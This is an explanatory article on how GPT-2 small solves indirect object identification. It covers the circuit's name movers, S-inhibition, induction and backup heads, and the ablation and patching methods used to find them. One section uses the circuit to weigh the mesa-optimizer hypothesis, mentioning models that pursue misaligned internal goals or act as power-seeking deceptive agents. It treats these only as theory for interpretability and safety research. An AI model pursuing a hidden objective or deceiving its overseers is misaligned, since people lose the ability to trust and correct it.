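# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small and what it shows about internal optimizers

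## The task, the model and the question of internal optimizers

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task that researchers use to study how language models work internally. The usual example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which any fluent reader finishes with "Mary". In November 2022 a team based mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an account of how OpenAI's GPT-2 small produces that word. The paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), attributes most of the computation to 26 attention heads, which are units that carry information from one place in the text to another. These heads and the connections between them form a circuit, the term for a subset of a model's parts that carries out a particular task.

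The circuit is more complicated than the task. Several heads do much the same job, some take over when others are removed, and a few make the right answer less likely. These complications later brought the result into an AI safety debate about whether trained language models might contain internal optimizers, which are processes that search among options for the ones that best serve some goal.

### The task

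Four positions in the sentence matter. "Mary" is the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject and occurs twice, first at S1 and then at S2. The last word of the prompt, "to", is END, where the model has to produce the next word.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. They used both orders of the opening names ("Mary and John", "John and Mary"), so a model could not succeed by always picking whichever name came first. A three-step rule completes all of these sentences correctly: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The rule doesn't require weighing consequences or planning ahead.

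### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained the family on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. According to its model card on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the small version has 124 million parameters and was trained to guess the next word. More precisely, the model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wang and colleagues chose names that are one token long, so we can mostly ignore the difference between words and tokens here.

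For each token in the prompt, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. At first, these numbers encode the token and its position in the text. Each of the model's 12 layers in turn reads from the stream, performs a computation, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself but carries information from each layer to later ones. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

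A layer has two parts. Its attention part comes first and consists of 12 heads working side by side, which makes 144 heads in the whole model. Researchers number both layers and heads from 0, so "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9. Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At each position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i$ from the residual stream, and at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the head then does this:

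$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. They determine which positions the head reads from, or "attends to". The values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes it. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two operations are separable. If a name-copying head at END puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", changing its query so that the weight falls on "John" makes it copy "John" instead. So one head can steer another by altering its query, without changing the second head's copying operation.

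The heads in a layer act independently and their outputs add up, so researchers can ask what head 9.6 alone contributes to an answer. But a head is not necessarily the natural unit of computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) describes small transformers trained on sequences whose hidden factors require independent updates. The attention circuits that carried out those updates did not have to be divided by factor. A head whose role is confusing may be doing part of a computation that several heads share.

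The other part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that transforms the numbers at each position separately. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in their main experiments and focused on the heads.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at END into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. To get probabilities, the model raises $e$ to each logit and divides by the total. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens therefore depends only on the gap between their logits:

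$$\frac{P(\text{IO})}{P(\text{S})} = e^{\,\text{logit(IO)} - \text{logit(S)}}$$

That gap, called the logit difference, is the standard measure of success on this task. It is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. Since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$, this corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John, or a 97% share for Mary if the two names were the only possible answers. Across all possible words, the right name had an average probability of 49%, with the rest going to the wrong name and to words like "the" or "them", which can also follow "gave a drink to". The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts.

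The logit difference varies considerably around its average of 3.56. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for a software library that many researchers in this area use, includes a sentence about Dan and Sid going to the shops. When Dan is the right answer, the logit difference is 1.72, or odds of about 6 to 1. When Sid is right, it is 5.28, or nearly 200 to 1. Some of that gap can come from a bias toward one name regardless of the sentence. Averaging over both versions cancels this bias, which is one reason for testing sentences in pairs.

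The logit difference is also easy to split into contributions from individual heads. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, logits are a linear function of the residual stream, which is the sum of the outputs of the model's parts. But the measure tracks only the choice between two names, and leaves out how the model comes to predict a name rather than some other word.

### Ablation and patching

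Adding up contributions shows only how each part directly affects the answer. To find out what depends on what, researchers change the model's internal computation while it runs.

Ablation means removing a part's contribution and measuring how much worse the model does. The crudest way is to replace the part's output with zeros. Suppose a head always writes 5 units along some direction in the residual stream, then adds 1 unit when the first name is the answer and subtracts 1 when the second is. Zeroing the head removes the information about the names, but also the constant 5 units, which later layers may rely on. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the names. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, repeats the warning.

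Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. In the example, the head would still write its 5 units, and only the part that varied would disappear. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the method deletes information that varies across the reference prompts and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Ordinary IOI sentences all contain a repeated name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the model needs for the task. They also averaged within each template separately to keep the grammar at each position the same. Researchers can test a whole circuit in the same way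 by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the logit difference remains.

Patching replaces the output of one part of the model with that part's output on a different prompt, whereas ablation replaces it with zeros or an average. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one part's value overwritten by the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about the landmark. Patching parts that only represent that the sentence is in English, or that it is about a location, has no effect, because both prompts share those features.

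For IOI, one can pair "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to", keeping the opening clause fixed. In TransformerLens' demonstration, the average logit difference, always measured as Mary minus John, is 3.55 on the first kind of prompt and −3.55 on the second. The model is then run on the "Mary gave" prompt with one internal value restored from the "John gave" run. A result of −3.55 means the restored value made no difference, 3.55 means it fully restored the original answer, and 0 means it moved the logit difference halfway back. Restoring the whole residual stream at S2 before the first layer must bring the answer back, because the prompts differ only at S2. Restoring values in later layers is more informative, because it shows where this still works.

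Copying a value from a working run into a broken one tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether the value is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but corrupting one breaks nothing. A researcher who only corrupted one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The IOI circuit contains heads roughly like this.

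Path patching is a finer version of this method in which the swapped value reaches only chosen parts of the model, while the rest proceed as before. If patching an early head changes the answer, that head might be writing the answer directly or changing where a later head attends. Patching only the path into the later head's query distinguishes these two cases.

### What counts as an internal optimizer

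The idea of an internal optimizer predates the IOI study by three years. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. They called a trained model that fits this description a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it, usually a form of gradient descent, the base optimizer.

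The definition concerns how a system works internally, not how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search; the search took place when somebody designed it. According to Hubinger and colleagues, plants similarly carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while human behaviour also comes from goal-directed processes in the brain. A heuristic here is a narrow rule that gives the right answer in some range of cases without comparing options against a goal. On the IOI task, a model could arrive at "Mary" by listing the candidate names, scoring each against a represented objective and taking the winner, or it could arrive at the same answer by following a fixed routine that routes the unrepeated name to the output.

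The worry behind the definition is that a model's internal objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to pursue red things instead, and no test in the training mazes would reveal this. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would then navigate skilfully to the furniture. A patchwork of heuristics can also fail in a new setting, but there is less reason to expect it to competently pursue the wrong goal.

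A next-token predictor seems an unlikely place to find an internal optimizer, since training rewards it only for predicting the next token of existing text. But by 2022 such models could write characters who made plans and pursued aims, and it was an open question whether the models did some planning of their own to produce them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several things a very advanced language model might be internally: a model of which tokens follow which, a predictive model of the world, an agent maximising its long-run predictive accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power.

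There were serious arguments for and against the idea that a transformer would learn to search internally. Training might favour search because it can be more compact than memorisation. A program that looks ahead at chess moves, for example, is far shorter than a book of every good opening. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which puts a hard limit on how many steps it can take before each token. Its layers also do not share weights, so it would have to learn a routine for evaluating options separately in each layer that used it. Experiments on a related question gave some support to the idea that a transformer could run a learning procedure internally. MIT News reported in February 2023 that models similar to large language models could hold smaller linear models in their hidden layers and train them on a new task. Fitting a small linear model is a kind of optimization, but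 it is very different from planning in the world.

Alignment researchers who tried in 2022 to say what they should look for had trouble defining "search". Textbook search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the results to narrow the field. The narrowing can be measured in bits of optimization, and picking one option out of $2^N$ takes $N$ bits. By that measure an image classifier also optimizes, since it reduces a vast range of possible pictures to a single label, but few people worry about that. People clearly do search, yet they seldom go through candidates one by one. A strong chess player looks for threats that any good move must answer, and someone planning a long trip knows before choosing a flight that they will need to get to an airport. A network might likewise search over constraints or subproblems without ever holding a list of complete solutions, so an experiment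 that found no such list would rule out only one form of search.

On this account, a general-purpose search process that takes its target as an input, so that changing the target redirects the whole process, would be more telling. The opposite possibility was that transformers contain nothing worth calling search and rely on a large collection of heuristics. Success at chess or mazes might be evidence of search, but it could not settle the question. Telling the two apart would require examining a model's internals, and the IOI circuit study was among the first to do so in detail for a real language model doing a natural task.

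### Two readings of the circuit

On the heuristic-patchwork reading, the circuit is typical of how language models work. Researchers examined a capability that looks unified from outside and found many narrow mechanisms that overlap and partly counteract one another. If other capabilities are built the same way, a model's competence is not evidence of a goal-directed process inside it, and internal optimizers become less likely.

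On the small-task reading, all of those findings are correct, but they don't support such a broad conclusion. A three-step rule solves IOI, so a model doesn't need search there, and we would expect to find none whether or not the model searches elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same point about noughts and crosses in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where they argued that simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training doesn't need to produce an optimizer. The choice of task may even partly explain the patchwork. Wang and colleagues noted that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to look redundant when one studies a narrow slice of what a model does. Two heads that duplicate each other on sentences about Mary and John may do different things on other text.

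## Tracing the computation: how the circuit was found and how it works

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the answer. They first looked for heads that directly change the scores of "Mary" and "John" at the end of the prompt, then for heads that control where those heads attend, continuing back to heads that respond to the repeated "John". At each stage, they used a method called path patching to identify the heads that mattered, and separate tests to infer what each head was doing. The evidence about which heads matter is generally stronger than the evidence about what they do.

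### Path patching

Path patching measures how much one head (the sender) affects a chosen later part of the model (the receiver). The receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream at END, from which the model computes its logits.

The method also needs two prompts. In this study, the original prompt was always an ordinary IOI sentence, and the second was its three-name counterpart, the kind also used for mean ablation. A head's output on the second prompt therefore contains nothing that would help the model choose between Mary and John.

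The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by the one from the first run and every other head frozen at its output from the second. The MLPs and normalisation steps recompute as usual. Save the value that reaches the receiver.
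4. Run it on the original prompt a last time, with nothing frozen, and overwrite only the receiver with the value saved in the third run. Everything after the receiver recomputes. Compare the logit difference with its normal value.

Freezing the heads in the third run lets us separate one path from another. If we freeze 9.9 and take the final residual stream as the receiver, head 8.6 can affect the answer only by writing directly to that stream. If we take 9.9's query as the receiver, we measure how much 8.6 affects the answer through that query. A "direct" path can still pass through MLPs, because the procedure recomputes them.

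Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A drop in the logit difference after patching a path means that the path normally helps the model predict the right name, and a rise means that it normally hinders this.

### Name movers

With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference the most. (Patching 10.7 and 11.10, the "negative name movers", raised it.)

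At END, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO name. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. Over 500 samples, the more attention a head placed on a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

They also tested copying separately from attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first layer's MLP, applied a head's value and output matrices as though the head attended only there, and converted the result to logits. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the original name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

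This is good evidence that the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, including "John", so the model's preference for Mary depends on where they attend.

### S-inhibition heads

An earlier head can influence a name mover through its values, keys or query. Wang and colleagues had already examined what the name movers copy, which depends on the values. They also reasoned that the keys at the IO position could contain little about the task, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before the words that identify who will give the drink. This left the query at END as the remaining route to investigate.

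Wang and colleagues used path patching to find that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 affect the name movers' queries. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the IO name. These heads therefore normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads.

The S-inhibition heads also act at END. On average they place 0.51 of their attention on S2, the second "John". Their output can steer the name movers away from S1, the first "John", without the S-inhibition heads attending much to S1, so the S2 position must already contain information about S1.

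### Finding the repeated name

Wang and colleagues traced the values that the S-inhibition heads read at S2 to find where that information comes from. Four heads had a significant effect.

Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 back to S1. These are duplicate-token heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the token after S1 ("went" in the example), as induction heads do. Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads as heads that continue repeated text: if "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head finds the earlier "B" and makes it more likely as the next token.

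An induction head can match "John" to "went", a different word, only because an earlier head has added information at "went" that the previous token was "John". Path patching into the induction heads' keys at that position found two such previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

Wang and colleagues checked these roles on meaningless text. They generated sequences of 100 random tokens, repeated each sequence once, and measured where every head in the model attended:

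- Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the immediately preceding token more than any others.
- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token.
- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy. They were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token.

These results show that the attention patterns are not specific to sentences about Mary and John, but they provide less evidence about what the heads output. An induction head would normally raise the score of "went", but here the S-inhibition heads use its output to locate the repeated name. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works, and they ran out of time to check whether the duplicate-token heads' weights compare tokens for identity and copy information about position.

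### The example sentence from start to finish

We can now follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" through the model. Work at different positions can happen in the same layer, but the main dependencies run in this order:

1. **At "went".** Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the first "John" and record that "John" came just before.
2. **At the second "John".** Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". In later layers, 5.5 and 6.9 find "went" using the record from step 1. Both pairs write that this name has occurred before, along with information about where.
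3. **At the final "to".** Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and copy this information to END.
4. **Also at the final "to", one or more layers later.** The copied information changes the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The model marks the second "John" as a repeat, and that mark later reduces attention to the first "John". The result matches the three-step rule of finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other, but the model doesn't appear to keep a list of names from which it deletes John.

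The circuit is a heuristic by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Its steps don't generate possible completions and check how well each would serve an aim. The name movers' attention comes closest, since it scores Mary above John, but those scores depend on which name was repeated, and there is no sign of an objective that the model could change to redirect the whole process.

### A trace without a second prompt

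Path patching depends on the choice of replacement prompts, so a trace that doesn't use them is a useful check. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) presents one that takes a single run per prompt. It splits each attention score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms, one for each pair of directions that the head compares at the two positions. Usually 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three, accounted for most of a score. Franco and Crovella then looked for the earlier heads that had written along those directions.

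Researchers later traced 256 IOI prompts, starting from the three name movers. Head 8.6 was a prominent input to both 9.9 and 10.0, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 were also inputs to 9.9. When they kept only the most frequent connections, about half the heads in their trace belonged to the 2022 circuit (a precision of 0.52), and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit. I would call this partial agreement, especially as the starting points came from the earlier study.

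Franco and Crovella also traced the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their analysis. They found that, very early on, the model adds the features that mark "Mary" as a possible target. In head 9.9, the strength of this signal cleanly separated names from other words. The name movers therefore use their keys to identify names and their query to determine which name to avoid.

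To check that the connections mattered, they removed only the part of a head's output that lay along the relevant directions. This typically changed the length of the affected residual stream vector by less than 1%. Removing almost any connection they tested still made the model worse at the task, and strengthening the same connections made it better.

### The position signal and the token signal

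The S-inhibition heads could be sending the name movers two signals, which Wang and colleagues called the token signal ("avoid John") and the position signal ("avoid the name in that place"). In an ordinary IOI sentence both point to the same name, so telling them apart requires an experiment in which they point to different names.

Wang and colleagues did this by running the model on the original sentence while replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs from an altered sentence. They used ordinary patching here so that later heads could respond to one another. In one altered sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John, so the token signal is unchanged. But John now comes first, so the position signal points to the place where Mary stands in the original. Other alterations invert the token signal or make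 it indicate an unrelated name.

They summarised the six results with a simple formula:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted signal. The table compares the formula with the measurements. The names in the first column show the kind of sentence that supplied the S-inhibition outputs, and the logit difference is always Mary's logit minus John's.

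| Names in the altered sentence | Position | Token | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mary and John … John (unaltered) | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Tom and Anna … Anna | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Anna and Tom … Anna | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

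The position signal is more than twice as strong. When the two signals conflict, position determines which name the model's output favors, which is still Mary in the third row but John in the fourth. In the last row, where both signals are inverted, the output favors John almost as strongly as it normally favors Mary.

The formula predicts the correct sign in all six cases and is off by 0.28 on average. Every measured value is higher than predicted, and adding a constant of 0.28 would cut the average error to about 0.10. The constant might reflect a small preference for the right name that reaches the output without passing through the S-inhibition heads. Because the formula fits two or three numbers to only six measurements, it is best read as a compact description of them. It does suggest that the two signals add together with little interaction.

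Wang and colleagues next asked whether the position signal came from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads' outputs with ones containing an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop, so the token signal must come mainly from elsewhere. The obvious candidate is the representation of "John" already present at S2, where the S-inhibition heads attend.

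The position and token signals have since become a test case for other interpretability methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, treats the two signals as variables to locate in the four S-inhibition heads. It scores a method by how closely the logits predicted from those variables match the model's actual logits after an intervention.

### What "position" means

The experiment showed that position mattered but not how the model represents it. Adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56), which ruled out the idea that the model simply records S1's place in the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues expected the model to use the distance between S1 and S2.

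This was hard to test with their prompts because all 15 templates join the opening names with "and". Replacing "Mary and John" with "John and Mary" changes the distance between the two Johns by two tokens, but also moves the first John from one side of "and" to the other.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that what mattered was whether the name came before or after "and". A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers try to describe each feature by looking at the text on which it is active. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small, using the combined output of that layer's attention heads, so a feature could be spread across several heads.

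Hundreds of features in layer 5 were active at S2 on at least one prompt. Kissane and colleagues removed them one at a time, and only three of the removals lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Those three features all responded to repeated tokens whose earlier copy was next to "and". Two mattered most when the earlier copy came before "and", and the third when it came after. The autoencoders for layers 3 and 6 contained similar features.

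Feature descriptions rely on human judgement, so Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without the autoencoders. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text both at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing those outputs, which is strong evidence against the distance explanation.

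They then made a much smaller change, replacing only the word "and":

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference retained |
|---|---:|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

Changing one word did more damage than changing the names and both distances together. But the result for "plus" suggests that the exact word is not all that matters. Most of the other replacements also make it less clear that the sentence opens with two people of equal standing. The model may be responding to a pair of joined names, which "and" most commonly signals, rather than to the word itself, and this experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

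The induction heads may be one reason for the dependence on "and", since they attend to the token after S1. If the subject comes first, as in "John and Mary", that token is "and".

Kissane and colleagues also found that the name "S-inhibition" describes only part of what these heads do. They followed the layer 5 features through head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, and examined how much attention 9.9 gave to the second opening name. The signal reduced this attention in "Mary and John … John", where the second name is the subject, but increased it in "John and Mary … John", where the second name is the right answer, so it also promotes the right answer directly. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the attention scores over 100 prompts.

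*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found evidence of a similar signal in the output of the S-inhibition heads. It replaced the output of head 8.10 with a single direction taken from the head's weights, and varied the direction's size and sign. One sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and the other made it avoid the second. The direction was the same for every prompt, so it could not contain the names. In these sentences the first name comes before "and" and the second comes after it, so this result is compatible with that of Kissane and colleagues.

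More recent work supports the idea that name order changes how the circuit operates. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used an improved version of the single-run method to trace a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups that depended heavily on name order, and the same heads received different signals in different groups. A diagram of only the connections between heads would not show these differences in signals.

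### Are the duplicate heads really duplicates?

Nearly every step in the circuit uses several heads of the same type. GPT-2 small as a whole also seems to have more induction heads than necessary. Kissane and colleagues used their autoencoders to look for differences between two of these, heads 5.1 and 5.5 in layer 5.

The features associated with head 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match than head 5.5, which acts on a single repeated token. After "A B C … A B", head 5.1 finds "C" because two tokens in a row have repeated. Tests on random sequences confirmed the difference. With a one-token match, head 5.1 gave the expected token less than 0.3 of its attention on average, compared with about 0.7 for head 5.5. With longer matches, head 5.1's average rose to more than 0.7.

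The result was the same on ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues took passages with a longer match and changed one earlier token, so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

This fits the IOI circuit, which includes head 5.5 but not 5.1. In the example sentence, "John" repeats but the word before it does not, so a head that needs two matching tokens has no match to detect. The study did not compare 5.5 with 6.9, the other main induction head in the circuit, so those two might still do the same job.

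Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of the model's 144 heads. They found that all ten were closely related for only 14 heads, and estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Head 10.2, for example, belongs to the IOI circuit as a backup name mover, but it also helps copy digits from earlier in a text and complete web addresses. Removing it harmed both of those tasks more than removing any other head in layer 10 did. The labels in the circuit therefore describe only what heads do in IOI sentences.

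### How the count reaches 26

The heads described so far make up about half of the published circuit. Wang and colleagues added three when they traced the keys of the S-inhibition heads. These keys help determine how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Head 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, and 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads, but their attention is more diffuse. Head 5.8, for instance, gives the token after S1 less than 0.1 of its attention. Wang and colleagues called these heads "fuzzy" and suggested that they amplify the position signal.

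The remaining heads are two negative name movers and eight backup name movers. The backup name movers take over much of the copying when the main name movers are removed.

| Class | Heads | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 |
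| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **26** |

The circuit contains 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 1.1%, which is the circuit's share of all possible pairs of heads and positions when each head is included only at the position where the circuit uses it.

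The 26-head circuit is one useful description of the computation, and other reasonable criteria give circuits of other sizes. Wang and colleagues kept backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they described as arbitrary. A workshop version of their paper gives the number of heads as 28, also in seven classes. The traces by Franco and colleagues contain an average of 85 components per prompt in GPT-2 small, but they count MLPs and token embeddings as well as heads, and they include whatever is needed to explain each traced attention decision.

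### What the trace leaves out

When the paper appeared, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recorded a discussion with three of its authors. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda listed open problems that included the role of the MLPs, the attention of the S-inhibition heads and the workings of several heads at the level of individual weights. Later research has made uneven progress on these problems.

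The MLPs remain the largest omission. Wang and colleagues found that removing the first layer's MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. Removing any one of the later MLPs did little, but removing all 11 together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The later MLPs might share some step of the task, or removing so many at once might disrupt processing that almost any task needs. Path patching doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it treats whatever the MLPs do between two heads as part of the direct path. Franco and Crovella also left the MLPs out of their trace.

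It is also unclear why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Wang and colleagues found no head with a significant direct effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries, and the three fuzzy heads that act through the S-inhibition heads' keys explain this only in part. Franco and Crovella found two active heads that the original study had not discussed. Head 2.8 attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds into S-inhibition head 8.6. Head 4.3 attends to the final preposition and the word before it. Grammatical information might therefore help direct the S-inhibition heads, but that needs a more specific test.

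Merullo and colleagues detected some of the connections from the model's weights, without running it. They first used a standard score for how strongly one head's output weights match another's input weights, but when applied to whole heads, it was too noisy to pick out pairs already known to interact. They then split each head's weights into 64 components and scored them separately. One component of head 8.6 matched head 9.9 far better than the rest, scoring five standard deviations above the average.

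Removing the best-matching component from a single S-inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to Mary over John by 7 to 14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. These channels carry much of the signal that decides between the names. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the channels' contents between closely matched prompts, the average logit difference fell by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

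The same approach found channels from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads, but no similarly simple channel from the previous-token heads to the induction heads. Researchers also only partly understand how the duplicate-token heads recognise a repeated name. Franco and Crovella found that 3.0 uses a broad set of its 64 directions when it attends to an earlier copy, whereas previous-token head 4.11 relies mainly on one. This would be expected if 3.0 compares the full identity of two tokens, but it does not show how the weights carry out the comparison.

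## Removing heads: backup heads, negative heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found eight of the circuit's 26 heads only after ablating others. Several heads seemed to do each job in the circuit, so they mean-ablated the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together to check whether they had missed any. This should have removed most of the model's preference for "Mary", but the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

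Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the damaged model and found other heads writing the answer. They called eight of these heads backup name movers, all of which passed the 2% cutoff and belonged to no other class. Of the two negative name movers, head 10.7 now raised the right answer's score, and the other lowered it less than before.

Later experiments agree that the backup heads matter much more once the name movers are gone. *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) both found this by removing whole groups of heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups compensate. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they kept the backups from responding by holding them at their original outputs,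 the logit difference fell by another 0.57.

The backup heads also respond specifically to the removal of the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth to the name movers whose removal did similar damage. After each removal, they ranked all the other heads by how much more each one mattered. A backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time after they removed the name movers, but only 40% of the time, slightly below chance, after they removed the matched sets.

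### What the backup heads do in an undamaged model

Only half of the backup heads look like name movers before anyone removes anything:

| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to the IO name and copy it, much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to S1 and the IO name, and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1 and favours the subject's name |
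| 9.7 | Attends to S2 |

Wang and colleagues say in their main text that head 9.7 copies the name at S2, but in their appendix they say it writes against that name. They did not thoroughly investigate the variety of behavior among the backup heads.

The backup heads are already active before any name mover is removed, so the word "backup" doesn't describe them well. In Gong and colleagues' intact model, their direct contribution is 0.57, over a fifth of the whole logit difference. Two of them, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the loss of the name movers, because they are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so no name mover's output reaches them. If their measured effect rises after the knock-out, the change must come from later processing, such as the MLPs or the final rescaling step.

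### Dropout, or a narrow view of the heads

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads exist because of dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's internal values at each training step. A network trained this way does better if it doesn't depend on any single part.

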